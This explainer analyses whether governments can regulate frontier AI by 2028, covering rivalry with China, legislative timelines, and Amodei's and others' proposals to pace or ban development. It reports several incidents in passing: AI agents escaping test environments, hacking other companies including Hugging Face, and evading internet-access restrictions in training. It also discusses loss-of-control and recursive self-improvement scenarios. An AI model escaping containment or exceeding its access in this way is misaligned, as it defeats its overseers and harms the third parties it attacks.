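# Can governments act on AI within two years? Rivalry between states, short timelines and the record of fast regulation

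## What the two-year horizon is and what counts as acting

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some developers, researchers and officials argue that governments have until about the end of 2028 to bring frontier AI under some kind of control, and that later action will matter much less. The two-year horizon is that period, counted from December 2026. It roughly matches the term of the US Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029.

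The speakers give different timescales. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told G7 leaders in June 2026 to expect systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two, according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, contrasts "a year or two" of further progress with the several years that Congress can take to act. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given Congress "maybe a year", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027, but he conceded on 30 November that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

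They agree even less about what governments should do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation that would make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators who work alongside the staff. It would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over AI research entirely, and slow frontier development overall enough for safeguards to keep up. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would make developers of advanced AI suspend their work until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. The first recommendation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,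 2026) is more modest. The paper, whose 22 authors include Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, asks policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their own research, because much of the evidence exists only inside the companies.

Most of the remarks about "a year or two" are forecasts rather than deadlines. Bizportal's *Programeri AI upozoravaju svetske lidere*, a Serbian article that relays Sky News on the G7 summit, has a headline giving world leaders two years to stop the developers, but none of the executives' remarks in it sets that deadline. Altman and Amodei talk about what machines may be able to do in a year or two, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about three to five years. Getting from "AI will be very powerful by 2028" to "governments must act by 2028" requires a further premise, that something happens around then after which governments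 can no longer do much.

### What would close the window

People in this debate call the remaining time a window. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that the window for effective global governance was open but might not stay open for long, according to allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026). Nobody can test such a warning without knowing which event would close the window, and different speakers have different events in mind.

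Many of the 2026 warnings rest on the possibility that AI research will come to run largely without people. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If they came to do the rest of the research too, a company could employ as many artificial researchers as its computers could run. Those researchers would build better models, which would in turn be better researchers, so progress would keep accelerating. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it is an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if historical returns to research held and nothing else slowed it. A legislature that then spent a year on a bill would be voting on a technology that had advanced as much as it would in ten years at today's pace. They therefore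 write that governments may lose their chance to act once such an explosion begins, and want them to prepare their measures beforehand.

They hold this view tentatively. Scarce computing power, training runs that take months, or research tasks that machines turn out to be bad at could all slow the loop. Observers also disagree about whether it has started. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some who see the early stages of a feedback loop and others who see something about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is nearer the first group. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he puts the chance of AI research with no humans involved at 60% or more by the end of 2028.

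A second candidate is the irreversible spread of a dangerous model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. If a company publishes the weights or a thief steals them, no regulator can get every copy back. The model might also spread itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could hold a lasting network of hijacked computers across the internet. Losing control of a model in any of these ways would only partly close the window for government action. A government could still regulate the next model, which some company would have to train in a large data centre at a known address.

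Companies could also become too powerful to regulate. In the European University Institute policy brief *Before AGI arrives*, Sucha (2025) says that private technology corporations control 85–90% of AI computing resources and talent, and warns of permanent "democratic disempowerment" if governments fail to act between 2025 and 2030. Companies gain this kind of power gradually, so governments have no date to plan around. A government might learn that it was too late only when it tried to pass a law and failed, and even then it would be hard to tell whether ordinary lobbying was the cause.

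The last candidate is a decisive lead for a rival. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into one that other states cannot counter, and how that prospect might tempt them to strike first. A country that fell behind would find that its domestic law no longer applied to the AI that mattered most.

These events call for opposite policies. A government that fears automated research has a reason to slow its companies down, while one that fears a rival's lead has a reason to speed them up. Some people fear both. Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development and also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

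### The four stages of a rule

People who agree on the event and its date can still disagree about whether a government acted in time, because a rule passes through four stages and people differ on which one counts as acting. A rule is enacted when a legislature adopts it or a leader signs it. It is in force when it is legally valid. It is applied when it binds the people or companies it covers. It is enforced when inspections or penalties back it up in practice.

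Suppose that in month 0 a government proposes a law requiring any company that trains a very large model to let an outside body test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. The law would also let a regulator forbid the release of a model that fails the test.

| Stage | What happens | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | The legislature passes the law | 12 |
| In force | The law is valid; the regulator starts to hire staff and write the test | 13 |
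| Applied | Companies must have their models tested | 36 |
| Enforced | The regulator makes its first inspections and imposes its first fine | 60 |

The minister who sponsored this law can correctly say that the government acted in a year, and a critic can correctly say that it took five. At the end of a two-year window, in month 24, the law has been valid for almost a year, but a company can still release an untested model without breaking it.

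The table simplifies what would happen. Some companies would start testing in month 12 because they expected the obligation and wanted to avoid rebuilding their procedures later. A law can also reach the later stages on paper while binding hardly anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites an American law of 2022 on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed it. The institute has a similar concern about a framework for frontier AI that would require a federal testing body to evaluate each model before release. The body could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The effect of such a requirement depends on the testing body's staff and tools.

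### How governments make rules, and where the time goes

A US president can issue an executive order with one signature. White House staff draft the text and Justice Department lawyers check it, which can take weeks. But an order is an instruction to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power, and the next president can revoke the order. If the order tells an agency to write a rule for companies, the process takes months because the agency normally has to publish a draft, collect and respond to public comments, and publish a final text, which companies may then challenge in court.

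A statute requires both chambers of Congress to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. Congress can do all of this in days when it wants to, but finding the 60 senators usually takes years. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders has to start again in January. After a statute passes, agencies often have to write rules, as they do after an order.

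In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, each settle on a version and then bargain over a common one. The result is law in every member state without a vote in any national parliament. The bargaining is slow, and legislators often add a further delay between the day a regulation enters into force and the day it applies, so that technical bodies can write standards and member states can appoint regulators.

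Treaties can stall at the most stages. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and then each must ratify it at home, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty typically enters into force once a stated number of countries have ratified it. If states have reason to cheat, they must also agree on how to verify each other's compliance. Leaders can avoid nearly all of this by issuing a joint declaration, which is not legally binding and can be finished at a single summit. Burnham's compact would presumably be a declaration of this kind, since the G20 normally produces political commitments rather than treaties.

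The instruments that a government can adopt quickly tend to be the least binding or the easiest to undo. Amodei proposes that companies agree on standards among themselves while legislation goes through, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

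Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, a pattern scholars call the pacing problem. The idea dates back at least to 1922, when the sociologist William Ogburn wrote about "cultural lag." Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to popularize the phrase "pacing problem," which he and two colleagues used in the title of a 2011 book. Marchant saw two causes. Laws describe a technology as it stood when legislators wrote them, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have become slower at doing so.

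Faster lawmaking would not solve a harder problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and fortunes depend on it, and steering it has become slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. If Parliament had acted faster, it would only have regulated the dust sooner. Collingridge advised favouring choices that are inexpensive to correct later.

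According to Amodei, Anthropic expected in 2023 and 2024 that AI would bring risks of biological weapons and of systems acting on their own, but it could not say what form those risks would take. It feared that a law written then would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers, so it supported laws that only required disclosure. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had arrived and that binding rules should follow.

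It is less clear whether anyone knows enough to write those rules. According to The Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Burnham in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A legislature that required adequate safeguards in 2027 would be asking for something that the government's own testers do not yet know how to recognise. With most technologies a government could wait a decade or two for better knowledge, but if the two-year claim is right, it cannot do so with AI.

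### Four positions

Some argue that rivalry with China leaves no room for binding rules. The Trump administration has rolled back rules in the hope of staying ahead of such rivals, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it through new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Others want to slow AI development so that governments can catch up, through either Amodei's pacing or Sanders's ban. A third group, including Winter and Bullock (2026) in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while governments build the powers and capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Still others think the two-year deadline is mistaken. They can point out that it has moved before, since Amodei was already saying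 in 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally "within two years", according to the news article *In 10 years, all bets are off*.

These camps have different values, but much of their disagreement is about facts: how soon a closing event could come, whether a rival would use the time that a slower country gave up, how quickly governments have made laws and treaties in the past, and whether anything governments have done about AI since 2023 yet binds a company. People's views on these questions affect which camp they join. Someone who expects automated research in 2028 and thinks a binding law takes five years would see little value in a plan to regulate later, unless governments already have the legal powers to do it. If the same person came to believe that Congress can act within six months of a bad enough scare, waiting would seem much more reasonable.

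## The case that rivalry with China leaves no room for binding rules

Those who hold this view include the leaders of the US government, who see AI as a contest with China that the United States is winning but could still lose, and who think binding rules would make losing more likely. Vice President JD Vance told a summit of world leaders and technology executives in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", and that the winners would be those who built the power plants and chip factories, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The administration set out this outlook that July in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and President Trump defended it in the autumn of 2026 against AI executives who wanted to slow down.

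Taken together, their statements make an argument in four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the upper hand in military and economic power.
2. China will not hold itself back, whatever the United States does.
3. Binding rules slow down the country that adopts them.
4. The United States can add rules later, once its lead is secure.

If all of this is true, the United States should not bind its AI companies now. How much power AI will bring, what China would do and how much rules would burden companies are empirical questions, but nobody can yet observe most of the answers. The last step depends on rules still working later and on someone then wanting to write them. The conclusion also requires a value judgement that coming second to China would be worse than the harms that rules might have prevented.

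### How well the steps hold up

Trump writes in the epigraph to the Action Plan that AI breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" and calls American technological dominance a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called victory "non-negotiable" in the White House press release *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

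Being first may not amount to winning. A six-month lead gives an advantage for six months, unless the leader uses that time to do something the rival cannot undo. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more concrete reason for staying ahead when he told CNBC in November that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that American companies at the frontier are the best defence (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His point about defence is reasonable, but his claim about where attacks come from does not fit the year's events. The Straits Times reported in *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies.

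Trump argues that China will not restrain itself because it "has no guardrails". When Ross Douthat objected, in a November interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump answered that whatever President Xi Jinping says there is law, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Taken literally, Trump's claim is wrong. China enforces strict rules on AI at home and has written AI oversight into its cybersecurity law, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Xi called in the summer of 2026 for more laws and early-warning systems to keep AI "always under human control".

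The argument can still hold, because it only requires China to keep developing frontier AI at full speed if the United States slows down, and the evidence for that is better. Vesti.bg reports that Beijing treats security rules at home and competition abroad as separate matters and does not want outside limits on development. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Chinese AI executives have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds either. But all of this evidence comes from a period when the United States has been racing, and nobody has seen what China would do if the United States stopped.

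Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that he credited America's open regulatory environment with attracting investment, and expected more than half of the $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary from a free-market think tank, describes the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to build a technology without first proving that it is safe.

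The dispute over AI regulation is about what a particular rule would cost. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that replacing differing state AI laws with a single national standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Even if the estimate is right, it mostly reflects how soon ordinary businesses start using AI, so it is weak evidence about whether a safety rule would delay OpenAI's next model, which is what matters for a race with China.

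A Utah bill would have covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that few companies reach. The largest of them would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the senate. Writing a plan and filing reports seems unlikely to delay a frontier company by months. The administration could still argue that the delays from fifty such bills would add up, but that would be an objection to the number of state laws more than to any one of them.

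The promise to regulate later has the least support. Trump came close to making it in Ireland, when he said "we can put guardrails" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Frudd reports that in November he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If AI keeps growing, more money will be at stake after the race than now, so a rule that seems too expensive in 2026 would seem even more expensive later, which is the problem Collingridge described.

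Even if all four steps were true, a country could win the race and lose control of the AI it won with. So the argument holds only if that danger is small or manageable. In September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. When Douthat told him that some AI executives see a 10% chance of the technology destroying humanity, Trump replied that China would have it anyway, and that the risk was less real than people said and could be managed.

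### Beijing's reasons for not slowing down

China also rejects calls to slow down. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei asked the industry to pace itself, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development instead (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Guo was asked about pace, but he probably complained about confrontation because the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security (Global Times, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*).

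An editorial in the state-backed Global Times was blunter, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global governance, according to Mint. The accusation has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes. A Chinese official who reads his proposals will find both a request that everyone slow down and a plan to keep China behind. The editorial also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of somebody losing control of the technology, because countries would have to learn from their mistakes separately.

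Beijing's argument explains why it distrusts American proposals, but it doesn't show that China would slow its AI development if the Americans became friendlier. In Xinhua's account, Guo didn't offer that. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for economic growth and global power, which would be reason enough to keep developing it. Yet China's cyberspace regulator has published an updated safety framework that warns of AI moving beyond human control, so the government has at least not dismissed that danger as a hoax.

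The two governments want much the same thing on pace. Before his summit with Xi in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Each government cites the other's conduct as a reason to press on.

### No binding rules, or light ones

The strong form of the argument is that the United States needs no new binding rules for AI. Trump defended it on 14 September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart (high IQ!) president". Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports that he also said the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over the companies. So even in this form of the argument, the president polices AI companies case by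 case with the powers he already has.

Trump's own example shows a weakness in this argument. He told Fox News that his administration had dealt quickly with Anthropic, which it had barred from government contracts as a security risk. But Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that a federal judge had already ruled the ban illegal. A president who acts quickly without a statute that clearly covers the case can lose in court.

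Later that month he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Others accept some binding rules, provided they are light and come from Washington. This weaker version of the case usually includes preemption, meaning a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Vance has said he wants to "regulate smartly", but he finds it suspicious that so many AI companies are begging for regulation and has compared their lobbying to a Trojan horse.

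Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, made the industry's case for a single standard at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected on the same panel to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

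The difficulties that Schruers described are real, but they would exist even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry only makes them more urgent. Fiefia's objection matters more for the two-year horizon. If Congress passed a three-year block in 2027, it would last until 2030, and the federal law's requirements would be the only ones any American legislature imposed on frontier companies through 2028. If those requirements were thin, the weak form would have nearly the same effect as the strong one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, raised this concern about the March proposal, calling it "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

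Trump moved towards the weak form in November. "I don't mind guardrails", he told *60 Minutes*, so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). The interview came out five days after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump may have changed his mind about the risks, or been preparing to bargain with a Congress his party no longer controls.

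Trump remained opposed to international rules in general. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

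### When would the lead be secure?

Critics can object that the argument for delaying binding rules until the American lead is secure could justify delay indefinitely. In August 2026 administration officials were warning that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. In September Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot". Both statements can be used to support going faster, the first because the lead is shrinking and the second because it is worth protecting. If every possible size of lead favours the same policy, the lead doesn't really decide the policy. The Action Plan has the same problem. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three officials who signed its introduction, call it a "roadmap to victory", but in the epigraph Trump calls for the United States to "achieve and maintain" its dominance,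 a goal with no end point.

The administration has two partial replies. Bessent gave one when CNBC asked how the United States could agree limits with China and also win. He called the two matters "very different". He said the United States must stay ahead in the race, but a promise by both sides to keep humans involved in major military decisions has nothing to do with competition. A limit that binds both countries equally doesn't change which one is ahead, so they can agree to it before either has a secure lead. This is a good answer for limits that each side can trust the other to keep, but it is less helpful for rules that bind only American companies. Even the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

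Trump's remark about a "deep second position" suggests the other reply, which is to ask how much of the lead a given rule would use up rather than whether the lead is big enough. On that test, the government could adopt a rule today if it used up little of the lead, and the Utah bill might well have passed. But someone would have to set a limit on how many months of lead a rule may use up, and Trump's remark doesn't include one.

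A supporter could also say that the race does end, because the first country to automate AI research may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it. With its lead secure, it could then take its time writing rules. But Chan and colleagues fear that the same event could deprive governments of their chance to act. If they are right, regulation might stop working just when it became safe to regulate.

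## The case for slowing AI development so that governments can catch up

A government that expects its rules to arrive too late can try to legislate faster or to make companies develop AI more slowly. Most of the events that might close the window would come when companies reached some level of capability, and how soon they reach it depends on how much effort they put in. The end of 2028 is therefore a forecast of what a few companies will have built by then if nobody slows them down, and slowing them could move the date later.

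The testing law in the earlier example began to bind companies in month 36, a year too late if governments have only two years to act. If all the companies worked at two-thirds of their present speed from the start, they would take 36 months to make 24 months of progress, and the law would begin to bind them just in time. The slowdown would matter much less to someone who thinks governments have ten years, because the law would be in force for years either way. It would also do little for someone who thinks they have three months, since it would give them only another six weeks. The argument appeals most to people who expect about two years, because the extra year would give a law like this time to take effect.

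The time governments have to act depends on the fastest company, though. If one developer halves its speed and a rival a month behind it carries on, governments gain about a month. So people who want to slow AI tend to end up asking governments to make every company slow down, even when they start with voluntary steps.

### Pacing development

Amodei came to this position during 2026. In June, he published an essay proposing rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release, but Amodei did not yet ask companies to develop models more slowly.

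In September Amodei backed a slowdown. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his view, nobody could say what researchers would do with the time, and the models were too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from how models misbehave, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Amodei now believes that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

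Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so he asks for a waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Third, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He considers a full pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

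Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was "right" (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*). Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, pacing would give governments little extra time to prepare for automated research, which happens inside the companies before they release anything.

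Employees of the companies had made a similar request in July, in a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI development, as quoted in The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which opposes the idea. The statement had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Of the signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, so the list is better evidence of opinion at Anthropic and OpenAI than at the other companies. About a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous.

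The September paper by Chan, Pachocki, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others gives a reason to slow down early. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, delaying companies by a month would hold back ten months' worth of progress at today's pace, and far more money and military advantage would be at stake than in a one-month delay now. The information about automation that the paper recommends governments collect would help them time a slowdown.

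Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, five weeks before the new Congress sits, with principles for a federal law. The most novel is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Human researchers could study the new model during the wait. A company could complete only about four to six such generations a year, however fast its AI worked. But the rule would not limit the size of each improvement, and a company might try to pass off one large improvement as several small ones. Amodei also wants authorities to be able to stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards fall short of its capabilities. States would be able to go further than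 the federal law in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Amodei wants to slow AI so that institutions have time to act, but a slowdown that covers every company needs one of those institutions, Congress, to act first. Until it does, the plan depends on companies slowing down voluntarily.

### Stopping at a threshold

Other people want to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The ban would have no fixed end date, so the case for it doesn't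 depend on whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty, though a short timeline makes it more urgent.

Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Sanders on the permanent ban, responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). For a government with two years to act, the suspension that Sanders also wants might matter more than the ban. Unlike the 2025 statement, it would cover advanced AI well short of superintelligence, and it would pause development before anyone had settled what the final rules should be.

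The choice between pacing and a ban depends on what researchers could do with the time. If a year or two of work would make powerful AI safe, pacing would provide that time with less sacrifice than a ban. If nobody knows how long the work will take, a delay of fixed length may end before it is done. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out in time that he was wrong. Thezvi also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and his only remaining reasons to object would be his confidence in safety and the benefits that a pause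 would postpone.

A ban on "superintelligence" would be hard to put into practice because the term describes what a finished system can do, while the law has to stop a training run before anyone has seen the result. Legislators would probably have to use a proxy such as computing power, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Pacing also has a measurement problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred the idea of "pacing" to that of a "pause".

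A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a middle course of flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would still allow AI to surpass human ability, which Casar and Sanders want to ban altogether.

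### What the companies have paused

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and began rolling out its new flagship model six days after the run restarted. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and set aside some of its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI responded with a wider pause on work with its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional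 safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026).

Those pauses followed accidents or close calls. Anthropic's delay in November is a better example of pacing, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if the work is not good enough by then. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, and it says it has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei says makes up for some of the lost time.

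Anthropic is also testing a short version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff may use it for safety work. A 14-day wait would permit 26 generations of models a year, far more than any company produces now, so the trial does more to test the procedure than to slow development.

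Anthropic at first slowed development without holding back products. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most advanced models, in the same month that it postponed pretraining its next model, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports. It has since paused further frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful account of the essay.

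The pauses show that companies can stop large training runs at short notice and start them again. But the pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. If every frontier developer had matched Anthropic's six weeks, a 24-month window would have grown to about 25 and a half months. Amodei's extra year would take eight or nine such delays across the industry.

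### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

The most common objection is that whoever slows down gives the lead to somebody less careful. No leading company paused after the 2023 letter, and Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company less than four months later. Anthropic's competitors did not all wait in 2026 either. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It also quotes Amodei calling his six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that binds all of those companies would answer the objection within the United States.

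The Dossier argues that a slowdown would not bind China, because nobody could check whether Beijing was keeping an agreement on pace, so in practice only the United States would slow down. Some of those who favour slowing reply that America could afford to do it alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and sometimes benefit from leaks or theft. The article compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who gains less from following if the leader slows down.

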